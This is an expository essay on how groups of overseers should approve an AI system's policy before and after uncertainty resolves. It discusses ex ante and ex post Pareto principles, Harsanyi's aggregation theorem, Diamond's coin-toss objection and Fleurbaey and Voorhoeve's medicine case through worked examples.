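# Unanimous Approval of AI Policies Before and After Uncertainty Resolves

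## Approving an AI policy before the facts are known

Ex ante approval is consent to a plan before anyone knows how the facts will turn out. For an AI system, the plan is its policy, a rule for what the system does after every possible sequence of observations. Its overseers are the people or bodies who must approve the policy. Theorists of social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have long disagreed about how much weight to give unanimous consent of this kind. Some hold that a group should adopt any plan under which every member expects to do better. Others consider the results the plan would bring once the facts are known, and would overrule a unanimous vote if those results were bad enough.

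Suppose five hospitals jointly buy an AI system to manage their nurses through the winter, and each sends one overseer to a panel. In October, the panel thinks all five hospitals are equally likely to have the worst flu outbreak. Under the proposed policy, the AI would move nurses from the other four hospitals to the one with the worst outbreak. Compared with leaving every nurse in place, that hospital gains 5 units of whatever its overseer cares about, and each of the others loses 1. Each overseer therefore expects a gain of (1/5 × 5) − (4/5 × 1) = 0.2 units, and all five vote yes.

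If the panel had waited until January and voted on the transfer alone, the vote would have failed. By then the outbreak would have been at, say, hospital C, and four of the five overseers would have stood to lose from the transfer. The same thing happens wherever the outbreak strikes, so a panel that needs unanimity and votes on each act separately leaves the nurses in place every winter, even though all its members wanted the plan. This is the main reason for approving whole policies. Another is that a panel would not have time to vote on each of the thousands of staffing decisions a system makes in a week.

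A plan is efficient if no change to it would help one person without hurting another. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), using distinctions from Holmström and Myerson (1983), shows that a plan that is efficient in advance is also efficient in every state, but the converse is not always true. To be efficient in advance, a plan must maximise the weighted sum of people's gains in every state under a single set of weights, whereas efficiency afterwards allows the weights to differ between states. In the hospital example, leaving the nurses in place is efficient afterwards but not in advance. When the outbreak is at C, that choice maximises the weighted sum only if C's overseer carries at most a sixth of the total weight. The same limit applies to each of the other four overseers when the outbreak is at their hospital, and five shares of at most a sixth cannot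 add up to one.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe the AI version of the problem, in which several individuals, companies or states ("principals") choose one policy for a machine before it starts work. *Policy Alignment* recommends the same standpoint even for a single person, which means judging everything the AI does later by that person's earlier beliefs.

### The vote in symbols

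A state $s$ is one complete way the unknown facts could turn out, and the hospital panel faces five possible states. A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns probabilities for the next action. Even the nurse problem, with five possible observations and six possible acts (send nurses to one of the five hospitals, or to none), has $6^5 = 7{,}776$ deterministic policies. The panel compares one policy with a fallback $f$, which takes effect if the policy is not approved.

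Overseer $i$ has a prior $p_i(s)$, the probabilities that $i$ holds at the time of the vote, and a utility $u_i(\pi, s)$ for what the policy brings about in state $s$. Expected utility is the average of those utilities, weighted by the prior:

$$E_i[u_i(\pi)] = \sum_s p_i(s)\, u_i(\pi, s)$$

Overseer $i$ approves when $E_i[u_i(\pi)] > E_i[u_i(f)]$, where $E_i$ is the expectation under overseer $i$'s own probabilities. Critch and Russell allow the priors to differ, but they assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and, knowing them, no longer wish to revise their own. They call this assumption critical. It is also demanding, since a panel meets it only after its members have talked through their disagreements.

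Under the ex ante Pareto principle, the group should prefer $\pi$ to $f$ if every overseer has a higher expected utility under $\pi$. The ex post Pareto principle applies the same test within a known state $s$, so if $u_i(\pi, s) > u_i(f, s)$ for every $i$, the group should prefer the outcome of $\pi$ in $s$ to that of $f$. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain when a group can satisfy both principles and still rank its options by expected utility. It can when everyone shares the same probabilities, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers, but generally not when people differ in both probabilities and utilities. Mongin and Pivato attribute this to spurious unanimity, in which people agree only because their conflicting beliefs and conflicting values cancel out.

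Mongin and Pivato report an objection from Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that what counts as a settled consequence under one description is a further gamble under a finer one. A panel that counts nurses can treat January's staffing level as a result, but how many patients will recover at that level is still uncertain. An evaluator who keeps refining the description can switch back and forth over which of two policies is better. A panel that wants to judge policies by their results therefore has to settle on a level of detail first.

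### Representatives and judges

Each of the five people who voted yes in October spoke for one hospital. An overseer may instead act as a judge, assessing the result for all five hospitals together. Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, from 1774, is the classic statement of this difference. Henry Cruger, newly elected to Parliament for Bristol, had told the voters that their instructions should bind their members. Burke, elected alongside him, disagreed. He told the voters that Parliament was an assembly of one nation with one interest, not a "Congress of Ambassadors from different and hostile interests", and that a member owed them his judgement as well as his industry.

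A representative's utility depends only on what happens to one party, while a judge's depends on what every party gets. Two representatives with the same beliefs may therefore still disagree in every state, but two judges with the same beliefs and the same values will agree.

Officials often hold both roles at once. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, discuss the US Preventive Services Task Force, which in 2009 recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. The Task Force had judged that for each woman the expected harms were modestly larger than the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if the Task Force's members are the women's agents, they should not advise a woman to do something she can expect to leave her worse off. But the members are also public officials with a duty of distributive justice, and in that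 role they should give extra weight to the women who end up worst off, including those whose cancer was not found in time.

### An overseer who would object in every state

Say that overseer $i$ rejects the result in state $s$ when $u_i(\pi, s) < u_i(f, s)$. Could $i$ have approved a policy and yet reject its result in every state to which $i$ gave positive probability? Not if $i$ maximises expected utility and keeps the same utilities throughout. The expected advantage of the policy over the fallback is

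$$E_i[u_i(\pi)] - E_i[u_i(f)] = \sum_s p_i(s)\,\bigl[u_i(\pi, s) - u_i(f, s)\bigr]$$

States with zero probability add nothing to this sum. In every other state the bracket is negative, and at least one such state exists because the probabilities add up to one. So the sum is negative, and $i$ must have voted no.

The proof doesn't involve the other overseers, so it holds whether or not they share $i$'s beliefs. It guarantees only that anyone who voted yes will favour the result in at least one state they thought possible. For example, a policy could have a 99% chance of −1 for everybody and a 1% chance of +100. Its expected value is +0.01, so a whole panel may approve it, even though there is a 99% chance that they will all wish they hadn't.

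Every overseer can reject the result in every state, then, only if one of the assumptions fails. Utilities may have changed between the vote and the result, because tastes changed or because someone who voted as a representative now speaks as a judge. Or the actual state may be one to which everyone's prior gave zero probability, as when a panel that planned for flu faces a cyberattack. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve build the same restriction to states with positive probability into their principle of full information. Under that principle, a person who knows that they would rightly rank two options a certain way in every such state should rank them that way now.

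The remaining candidate to drop is expected utility, which has many critics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's values may have no common scale, that their preferences shift with context, and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. But dropping it does little to help a panel, because the argument also works with a much weaker rule called statewise dominance, which says that an option that is better in every possible state should be preferred beforehand. Mongin and Pivato note that decision theorists find this rule compelling and that many rivals of expected utility theory keep it.

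Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends the rule by imagining an omniscient being who shares your preferences over final results. You would take its advice if you could get it. When one option is better in every state, you already know what the being would advise, so you should choose that option. An overseer who votes for a policy whose result they would reject in every state is ignoring that advice.

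Apparent counterexamples tend to misdescribe the results. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine someone choosing between going for a run and watching the Oxford–Cambridge boat race. Much of the fun of watching lies in not knowing who will win, so if the person knew the winner in advance, the run might be better whichever crew won. But that gives them no reason to run when they don't know the winner. In that case, the result of watching if Oxford wins is "watched in ignorance, and Oxford won", which may well be better than running.

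### Regret when everyone shares the same beliefs

The hospital panel now considers a policy under which the AI buys medicines for all five hospitals from one cheap supplier. The overseers agree that there is a 95% chance that every hospital gains 10, and a 5% chance that the supplier fails and every hospital loses 50. Each overseer therefore expects a gain of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 50) = 7. All five approve the policy, but the supplier fails and they all regret approving it.

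Their regret doesn't show that they were wrong to approve. They would have voted differently if they had known the state, but none of them could have known it. A panel that refused every such offer would avoid the losses but give up an average of 7 per hospital per decision, or about 700 over a hundred independent decisions. Even the critics of ex ante Pareto accept that later regret doesn't make approval wrong in such cases. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider a gamble that affects only one person and is better than the safe option in one state and worse in the other. No choice is sure to match the one that would be best with full information, so their case against unanimous approval doesn't apply to it. Fleurbaey extends the point to groups, arguing that if everyone fares as well as everyone else in every state, the population is like a single person taking a risk, and its unanimous preference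 should prevail.

Some people resist this when the bad state is a disaster for everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects that their intuition draws on a hidden worry that a catastrophe for one generation endangers the next. He replies that the model already counts everyone affected, including future people. That reply is sound for the model, but it applies to a real panel only if the members' utilities cover everyone the failure would hurt. Five hospital overseers, for example, may not have counted the patients of a sixth hospital that buys from the same supplier.

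A loss can still be evidence of a mistake. The purchase is worth approving only if the chance of failure is below one in six, so the vote was an error if the evidence available at the time pointed to a 20% risk. An overseer who had put a one-in-ten chance on the true risk being 20% instead of 5% should raise that to about three in ten after one failure. Or perhaps the AI could have spotted the failing supplier in time. A policy of buying unless the warning signs appeared would then have been worth +9.5 to everyone, and the panel should have chosen it over the policy worth +7, though it was still right to approve that policy rather than nothing.

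Under the nurse policy, by contrast, four of the five overseers object to the result in every state. Each overseer objects in four states and is glad in one, as the proof requires. With more overseers and states, the share who object can get arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, with a hundred overseers and a hundred equally likely states, 99 can object in every state, provided that the one who benefits gains more than 99 times what each of the others loses.

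A representative who has lost 1 sees this as another lost gamble, but a judge could have foreseen the pattern of outcomes. Fleurbaey argues that when the final distribution is certain and only who gets which outcome is unknown, learning the state would tell an impartial evaluator nothing relevant. The judge therefore can't use uncertainty as an excuse.

What the judge should conclude depends on something that the gains and losses leave out. Compare the nurse policy with a scheme in which every hospital pays 1 into a fund, and the AI buys a scanner worth 6 for whichever site passes a survey, each being equally likely to be the only one that does. The votes are identical. The final positions are not, if an outbreak without extra nurses costs a hospital 8:

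| | Hospital that gains | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, fallback | −8 | 0 |
| Nurses, policy | −3 | −1 |
| Scanner, fallback | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner, policy | +5 | −1 |

The nurse policy is a form of insurance that raises the total and narrows the gap between the hospitals in every state, so a judge who cares about equality has good reason to approve it. The scanner scheme also raises the total, by 1 in every state, so a judge who simply adds up utilities will approve both. But a judge who counts a loss as more than 1.25 times as important as an equal gain will reject the scanner result in every state and, by the proof above, must also vote against the scheme in advance. If the five overseers vote for the scheme as representatives and later assess it as judges of that kind, all five, including the winner's overseer, will reject the result whichever site passes.

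In a larger-scale example from Fleurbaey with the same structure, climate change will either help the far north and south and hurt the tropics, or do the reverse. In both scenarios, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. Nobody's expected utility falls, because everyone might be among the winners. An evaluator who looks only at individual expectations therefore has to call climate change harmless, despite knowing that it will make the distribution much worse.

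Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, takes the opposite side. Hare argues that it is fine to act in the expected interests of one person, and that many dealings with individuals may add up to a dealing with a group, so one should do what is best in expectation for everybody. The step from individuals to the group looks safest where each hospital has a separate draw. With five independent one-in-five chances of a scanner, there is a 33% probability that no hospital wins and a 26% probability that two or more do. A judge who weighs losses at 1.5 times gains would welcome the result if there were two or more winners and reject it otherwise, so dominance no longer decides the matter. With a single draw for all five, the judge knows beforehand that there will be one winner and four losers. The disagreement is over whether that knowledge should count against a gamble that is good for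 each hospital individually, and Hare's argument puts the burden of proof on those who think it should.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out that a person's prospects under a policy can depend on how one picks that person out, so it can be unclear whether everyone expects to gain. Hospital C expects +0.2 from the scanner scheme. But "the hospital whose site will pass" expects +5, and "the largest hospital whose site will fail" expects −1, though both phrases refer to hospitals among the same five. Under these descriptions, the scheme is not better for everyone in advance. A panel whose members vote under their hospitals' names can naturally use those names, but the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't by itself determine which descriptions to use.

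People disagree about how much unanimous approval is worth. The cases they dispute differ in whether the overseers share the same beliefs, whether some overseers have information that the others lack, and whether fairness is thought to depend on people's chances or on their outcomes.

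## One indivisible good and two claimants

Suppose A and B have equal claims to a good that they can't share, and a panel has to decide who gets it. The panel could give the good to A, or it could toss a coin. Everyone agrees that the coin is fair, and nobody has private information, so they can disagree only about whether giving each person a chance has value in itself.

The economist Peter Diamond used this case to object to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that a group that meets certain conditions, which look mild, must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If A and B have equal weights, such a group is indifferent between the award and the toss, so anyone who prefers the toss must reject one of the conditions.

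### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group choosing between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, which everyone accepts. (When people's beliefs differ, the theorem generally fails.)

Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the group's. That is, the preferences rank all the lotteries without cycles, the ranking doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly, and it satisfies independence. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change how they rank. In symbols, for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any $\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \le 1$,

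$$p \succeq q \iff \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succeq \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$$

The group must also respect unanimity, in the sense that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility $W$ is a weighted sum of the members' utilities $U_i$, plus a constant:

$$W(p) = a_1 U_1(p) + \dots + a_n U_n(p) + b$$

So far, some of the weights could be zero or negative. Mongin and Pivato explain that the weights can all be positive if the group must also prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

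The proof relies on linearity. Someone who satisfies the axioms values a mixture of two lotteries at the average of their separate values, weighted by the probability of each lottery, and so does the group. By the unanimity condition, the group is indifferent between two lotteries if each member has the same expected utility under both, so $W$ can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Since $W$ also turns mixtures into weighted averages, it must be a weighted sum of those expected utilities plus a constant.

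Suppose A and B each get a utility of 1 from having the good and 0 from not having it, and the group's utility is $w_A$ if A has it, $w_B$ if B has it, and 0 if neither does. Then a lottery that gives the good to A with probability $x$ and to B with probability $y$ is worth $x w_A + y w_B$ to the group. Since $x$ is A's expected utility and $y$ is B's, this is a weighted sum of their expected utilities.

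Unanimity constrains the group's values if there is also an outcome in which both people get a good. A 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, as does a 50% chance of A alone and a 50% chance of B alone. Both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be too, and the value of both getting a good must equal $w_A + w_B$.

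The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, point out that halving all the numbers in one person's utility function requires doubling that person's weight to keep the same group ranking. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone decides how to compare A's units with B's. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which the group's ranking stays the same when people swap utility functions. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that such a condition makes sense only for a rule that covers many possible sets of utility functions; Harsanyi's theorem takes a single set as given.

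The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also doubt that the sum is utilitarian. Utilitarians add up well-being, but the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank lotteries, and the axioms don't guarantee that the two are the same. Fleurbaey and colleagues give the example of people whose well-being is the cube of their utility. Suppose one option gives two such people utilities of 2 each, and another gives them 3 and 0.5. With equal weights, the first has the higher total utility, 4 to 3.5. But total well-being is 16 under the first and about 27 under the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second. Mongin and Pivato think that Sen's supporters have shown only that utility *might* fail to measure well-being, and that some of them write as if they had shown that it does fail.

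Diamond's case requires only a group that is indifferent between A having the good and B having it, which is plausible if the two are alike in every relevant way. The case therefore doesn't depend on how these arguments turn out.

### Which axiom the coin breaks

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) compares two policies. Policy 1 gives the good to A, so the utilities of A and B are (1, 0) whether a coin lands heads or tails. Policy 2 gives (1, 0) if the coin lands heads and (0, 1) if it lands tails. With equal weights, the utilities sum to 1 in both states under both policies, so the group is indifferent. Diamond prefers Policy 2 because it gives B a fair chance.

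Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, trace the conflict to the independence axiom. The group is indifferent between an award to A and an award to B. Mixing each of these half and half with an award to A gives an award to A in the first case and the coin toss in the second. Independence requires the group to be indifferent between these mixtures too, so a group that prefers the toss violates the axiom.

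The other conditions still hold. A and B can both still maximise expected utility, and there is no unanimous preference for the group to override, because A prefers Policy 1 (1 against 1/2) and B prefers Policy 2 (1/2 against 0). If A and B sat on the panel as representatives and the fallback was an award to A, A would veto the toss. They would both vote for it if the fallback was that nobody got the good. From here on, the panel consists of judges with no stake of their own, and the fallback is an award to A.

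### Why the judges want to toss again

Suppose that each judge scores a prospect by adding the square roots of the two expected utilities, $x_A$ and $x_B$:

$$S = \sqrt{x_A} + \sqrt{x_B}$$

The sum of the square roots of the two claimants' chances is highest when the chances are equal. Giving A the good with certainty scores $\sqrt{1} + \sqrt{0} = 1$, while the toss scores $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$, so every judge approves the toss.

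Now the coin lands heads. A judge who starts afresh sees that A is certain to get the good and B has no chance, which again scores 1, while a new toss would again score 1.41. After tails, the names are reversed but the scores are the same. Every judge therefore wants to undo the result of the toss they approved, whichever way it went. If they undo it and toss again, they will want to undo the next result too, and nobody will ever get the good.

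These judges would still prefer another toss every time even if each one used up a tenth of what was left of the good, and after ten tosses only about 35% would remain. They would stop only if a toss used up at least half of what was left.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that nobody who maximises expected utility can approve a policy and then reject its result in every state. These judges don't maximise expected utility, because their score isn't linear in the probabilities. They also haven't rejected the result in the proof's sense, which would mean ranking it below what the fallback would have produced in the same state. After heads, A has the good, as under the fallback, and after tails, B has it, which the judges think is equally good. They prefer a new gamble to the result, but that gamble will also end with one person having the good and the other having nothing. So the final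 result of one toss or two is no worse than the fallback's in any state.

The judges do violate a companion rule that Fleurbaey calls weak dominance, which requires that an option at least as good as another in every state also be at least as good before the state is known. The award to A is as good as the toss in both states, yet the judges rank it lower beforehand.

The problem becomes more serious if the toss uses up some of the good. Bradley and Stefánsson show this with three people in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, but two are enough. If a single toss uses up a tenth of the good, it scores $2\sqrt{0.45} \approx 1.34$, and the judges still prefer it to giving A the whole good. Yet the final result scores $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ in both states, compared with 1 for the fallback. Every judge therefore approves a policy whose final distribution they all rank below the fallback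 in every state, which also violates the strict form of statewise dominance.

The omniscient being in Fleurbaey's defence of that rule would tell the judges to skip the toss and save the tenth. But the being knows how the coin will land, and a toss gives nobody a chance if the person assigning heads and tails already knows the result. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a judge who cares about chances should avoid learning the result before deciding who wins on heads. Such a judge tosses the coin partly to give each claimant a chance, and the being's advice doesn't take that into account.

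### Whether a chance is worth anything

The easiest way to avoid endless tossing is to agree with Harsanyi and keep adding up utilities. A judge who does this is indifferent between awarding the good outright and tossing a coin for it, and is still indifferent about tossing again afterwards. The judge may well use a coin to break the tie, but won't give up any of the good to do so, because if the toss uses up a tenth of it, the total falls from 1 to 0.9.

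They might give something up for a toss that had other benefits. Epstein and Segal cite the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers off an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, since this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". Harsanyi can accept the point about partiality. If officials who are free to choose will take bribes or favour their friends, a lottery leads to better results, and those results belong in the sum. The point about equal footing is Diamond's, and on Harsanyi's view it has no weight of its own.

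Harsanyi defended that view in 1975 by arguing that someone who chooses for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Mongin and Pivato report Sen's reply that this begs the question. Diamond's example is meant to test whether those standards include independence, so one can't assume they do.

Harsanyi's other argument was that people's lives are already the result of a "great biological lottery", so there is little reason to think a bureaucratic one would be fairer. Nobody thinks we should improve on nature by reshuffling everyone's genes at random. Epstein and Segal agree that we shouldn't, but they don't think this counts against their view. If everyone had an equal chance before birth, another draw adds nothing, just as a second coin toss adds nothing to the first. Mongin and Pivato mention a different answer from Grant and colleagues, who argue that uncertainty about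 who you will be needn't follow the same rules as uncertainty about what you will get.

How well Harsanyi's argument works depends on why A was going to get the good. If it's because A's cousin runs the office, it's not much comfort to B that B might have been born into that family. Still, the argument gives anyone who values equal chances a reason to say when the chances have to be equal.

### Counting the toss as part of the outcome

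The philosopher John Broome proposes keeping expected utility but describing outcomes more fully. Fleurbaey explains the idea using Diamond's example. If fair chances matter, losing a fair toss is better than never having had a chance, and utilities that treat the two as equal leave something out.

Suppose that having had a fair chance is worth 0.2 to whoever loses. The toss then leads to (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), which sum to 1.2 in both states, compared with 1 for the award. A judge who adds up utilities therefore prefers the toss without violating independence or dominance. Even if the toss uses up a tenth of the good, the sum is 1.1 in both states, so counting the value of a fair chance makes the toss better in every state where it had looked worse.

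Whether this stops the judges from tossing again depends on what the 0.2 is for. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that overriding the result would destroy the benefit that the first toss gave. This is a good objection to a panel that would toss again after heads but let tails stand, because A's overall chance would be only 1/4 and B's would be 3/4. It doesn't apply to a panel that would toss again after either result, since both people's overall chances would still be 1/2. One could object that this second panel's extra toss gains nothing because the chances were already equal, or that A now has a right to the good. Bradley and Stefánsson consider the latter explanation compatible with their own.

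A common worry about Broome's proposal is that it empties the axioms of content. If one judge can add 0.2 for a fair toss, another can seemingly add 0.2 for every further toss. The second judge would never want to stop tossing, yet would satisfy independence at every step. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves describe the axioms as "formally" satisfied when outcomes include chances.

One could limit what goes into the description. Fleurbaey is willing to include having had a chance of winning, since it is a fact about one person, but wants to keep concern about inequality between people out of individual utilities. This limit excludes some things, but it doesn't settle the value of a second toss. A judge needs a view of what fairness is to settle that, and the answer then depends more on that view than on the axioms.

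Another difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "A wins a fair toss" with certainty. But a toss that A is certain to win isn't fair, so no panel could face that option. The more history an outcome includes, the fewer of these lotteries are possible, and the less obvious it is that a rational group must have preferences over all of them. The axioms still constrain the judges, I think, but much less than they seemed to.

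### Remembering the toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagines a mother with one gift and two children. She prefers drawing lots to simply giving the gift to either child. After one draw, she refuses to draw again because the losing child has already had an equal chance. Her preferences after the draw depend on what could have happened, so she doesn't need to redescribe the gift.

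The argument that the mother must be inconsistent assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, an assumption decision theorists call consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that this is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that people like her reject, and calls the reply compelling. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends a similar position. If people value prospects for their own sake, not just for the outcomes they may lead to, their behaviour over time doesn't prove them irrational.

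These replies show that the mother can be consistent, but not that she is right to look back. Looking back is often a mistake, as when someone finishes a bad meal because they have paid for it. The mother's case is different because the past affects what she owes each child. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues more generally that a group, unlike an individual, has good reason to take account of things already gone.

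Epstein and Segal turn the mother's attitude into a rule. They assess everyone's chances at one relevant time, before the toss, and keep to that assessment afterwards. If $V$ is the group's score at that time, the score of an option $p$ after the toss is

$$V^*(p) = V(\alpha q + (1-\alpha)p)$$

Here $q$ is what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and $\alpha$ is the probability of its landing that way. After heads, letting A keep the good gives each person an overall chance of 1/2, which scores 1.41. Tossing again gives A an overall chance of 1/4 and B 3/4, which scores $\sqrt{0.25} + \sqrt{0.75} \approx 1.37$. So the judge lets the result stand, and does the same after tails.

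In place of independence, Epstein and Segal assume that if a group is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between a 1/3–2/3 mixture of them and a 2/3–1/3 mixture. They also assume that if some members prefer one of these lotteries and some prefer the other, the group prefers an even mixture to either one. Together with their other conditions, this makes the group's score a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. A simple example is the product of those expected utilities, which is 1/4 for the coin and 0 for the award.

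They use the product in an example that shows what a panel loses by starting afresh. Two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. For each person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units together are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each expects $5 + 2 = 7$, so the product is $7 \times 7 = 49$.

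After the toss, the original plan would give the winner a utility of 12 and the loser 2, with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would change the utilities to 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so a judge who maximizes the product afresh after the toss diverts the money. But if judges do this whichever way the coin lands, each person's expected utility is only $(10 + 3)/2 = 6.5$, and both would have preferred the original plan. Epstein and Segal's rule keeps that plan because it also counts the branch that didn't happen. With that branch included, the plan still scores 49, while diverting the money scores $6 \times 7.5 = 45$.

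The drawback is that the loser's interests count for less after the toss, because the loser would have done well if the coin had landed the other way. That may be hard to justify to someone who now has neither the health nor the extra money. An evaluator who judges by the final distribution, as Fleurbaey recommends, has no such reason to discount the loser's interests.

Epstein and Segal also leave open when to assess chances, and the choice can change the vote. Suppose A was going to get the good as the elder of two siblings, who were equally likely to be born first. A judge who assesses chances before the births scores the rule "give it to the elder" at 1.41 and a toss that uses up a tenth of the good at 1.34, so she votes against the toss. A judge who assesses chances today scores the award to A at 1, so she votes for the same toss. They use the same formula and agree on every fact, but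 only the first accepts Harsanyi's natural lottery, here the order of birth, as a substitute for the toss.

### What a consistent panel has to accept

The table gives the scores for a toss that costs nothing. After the toss, "keep" means letting the result stand.

| How the judges score options | Before: award to A / toss | After heads: keep / toss again | After tails: keep / toss again |
|---|---|---|---|
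| Sum of utilities | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Square roots, starting afresh | 1 / 1.41 | 1 / 1.41 | 1 / 1.41 |
| Square roots, chances assessed before the toss | 1 / 1.41 | 1.41 / 1.37 | 1.41 / 1.37 |

Only the judges who start afresh want to undo the result, and they all want to whether the coin lands heads or tails. Representatives would disagree with each other. After heads, B would ask for a new toss and A would refuse, and after tails their positions would be reversed.

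To be consistent, the judges have to give up either the idea that a fair chance has value in itself or the habit of starting afresh. If they keep the value of chances, they must accept that the same final holdings can deserve different treatment depending on how they came about. They must also agree on the time at which chances count and accept that they will sometimes choose a toss that leaves less to hand out in every state.

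Bradley and Stefánsson consider a judge who knows that they will abandon the plan after the toss and can't commit themselves to it. If the toss has any downside, that judge does best to give the good away directly, and the chance of a fair procedure is lost. So the panel should approve the toss, the assignment of heads and tails, and the finality of the result in a single vote, before anyone can see the coin. Requiring unanimity for any later change would protect a winner who had a representative on the panel, but it wouldn't stop judges who start afresh, since they would all vote to toss again.

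## Two medicines with the same total risk to each child

Diamond's judges could only choose how to give a whole good to one person. Their choice would have been harder if they could also have given both people something, though the total would be slightly lower. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use a case with this extra option to argue that a judge should sometimes overrule approval that everyone gave before the uncertainty resolved.

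Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, have excellent sight but will soon go blind from natural causes. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and give it to both boys. The safe medicine leaves each boy with a considerable impairment. He will be able to make out basic shapes at a moderate distance and read newsprint with difficulty, but he won't recognise a friend across the street. The risky medicine saves one boy's sight completely and leaves the other with a severe impairment, able to make out basic shapes only at a short distance. Each boy is equally likely to be the one whose sight is completely saved, and nobody can find out in advance which it will be.

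On a scale where full sight has a utility of 1, the considerable impairment has 0.8 and the severe one 0.65:

| | State 1: Adam / Bill | State 2: Adam / Bill | Expected: Adam / Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 1 | 0.825 / 0.825 |

Suppose each boy has a guardian who votes only in that boy's interest, and the safe medicine is the fallback. Both guardians vote for the risky medicine because its expected utility is 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the safe one. The utilities reflect how a rational guardian would trade off the results under risk. A guardian who assigns the considerable impairment a utility of 0.8 would give up the safe medicine for a gamble between full sight and the severe impairment if the chance of full sight were above 3/7, or about 43%. The risky medicine offers a 50% chance.

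### What Teresa would do if she knew the state

Teresa is a judge here because she cares about how both boys end up. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve ask what she would do if the second medicine were certain to favour Adam, giving him 1 and Bill 0.65. This pro-Adam medicine has a higher total than the safe medicine, 1.65 against 1.6. But they assume that Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off and would rightly choose the safe medicine for Bill's sake.

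If Teresa knew that state 1 would occur, the risky medicine would be the pro-Adam medicine under another name, and she would choose the safe one. In state 2 the boys change places and she would choose the safe one again. She can work all this out without knowing the state. The first part of Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information therefore requires her to prefer the safe medicine now, as she would in either state. This part is statewise dominance, applied to the judge's ranking of results for both boys. Writing Adam's utility first,

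$$(0.8,\,0.8) \succ (1,\,0.65) \ \text{ and } \ (0.8,\,0.8) \succ (0.65,\,1) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{safe} \succ \text{risky}$$

The ex ante Pareto principle gives the opposite ranking, because each boy expects more from the risky medicine. Teresa must therefore give up one of the two principles or her preference for the safe medicine under certainty. Harsanyi's theorem leads to a similar conflict for a judge who maximises expected utility, whereas Teresa only has to accept dominance.

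The guardians don't face this conflict. For Adam's guardian, the risky medicine is better in state 1 and worse in state 2, so dominance doesn't apply. If the guardians learned the state, exactly one of the two would object, whichever state it was. Judges who share Teresa's values would all object in both states. So, as with the scanner scheme, a panel's unanimous yes can turn into a unanimous no if its members vote as guardians and later assess the result as judges, or if they are judges throughout but defer to the guardians when they vote.

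Teresa might tell the unlucky boy that she did the best she could for him with the information she had, just as his own guardian would have. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian's approval matters only as a guide to the boy's interests. Suppose Teresa knows that a medicine will favour Adam, but the guardians think it could favour either boy. Both guardians approve it, but she can't justify it to Bill by citing his guardian's approval, because that approval rests on a mistake. She also can't cite it if she doesn't know which boy the medicine will favour but could easily have found out. In the original case she can't find out, but she already knows what she would do whichever boy it favours.

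That last step is the most open to question. In the first two situations, somebody has or could get information that would protect Bill. In the original case nobody could get such information, and his guardian's vote is as good a guide to his interests as anyone has. Teresa knows that one of the boys will end up well below the other, but not which one. That matters a lot to someone who cares about how the boys' results compare, but little to someone who sees the job as serving each boy separately.

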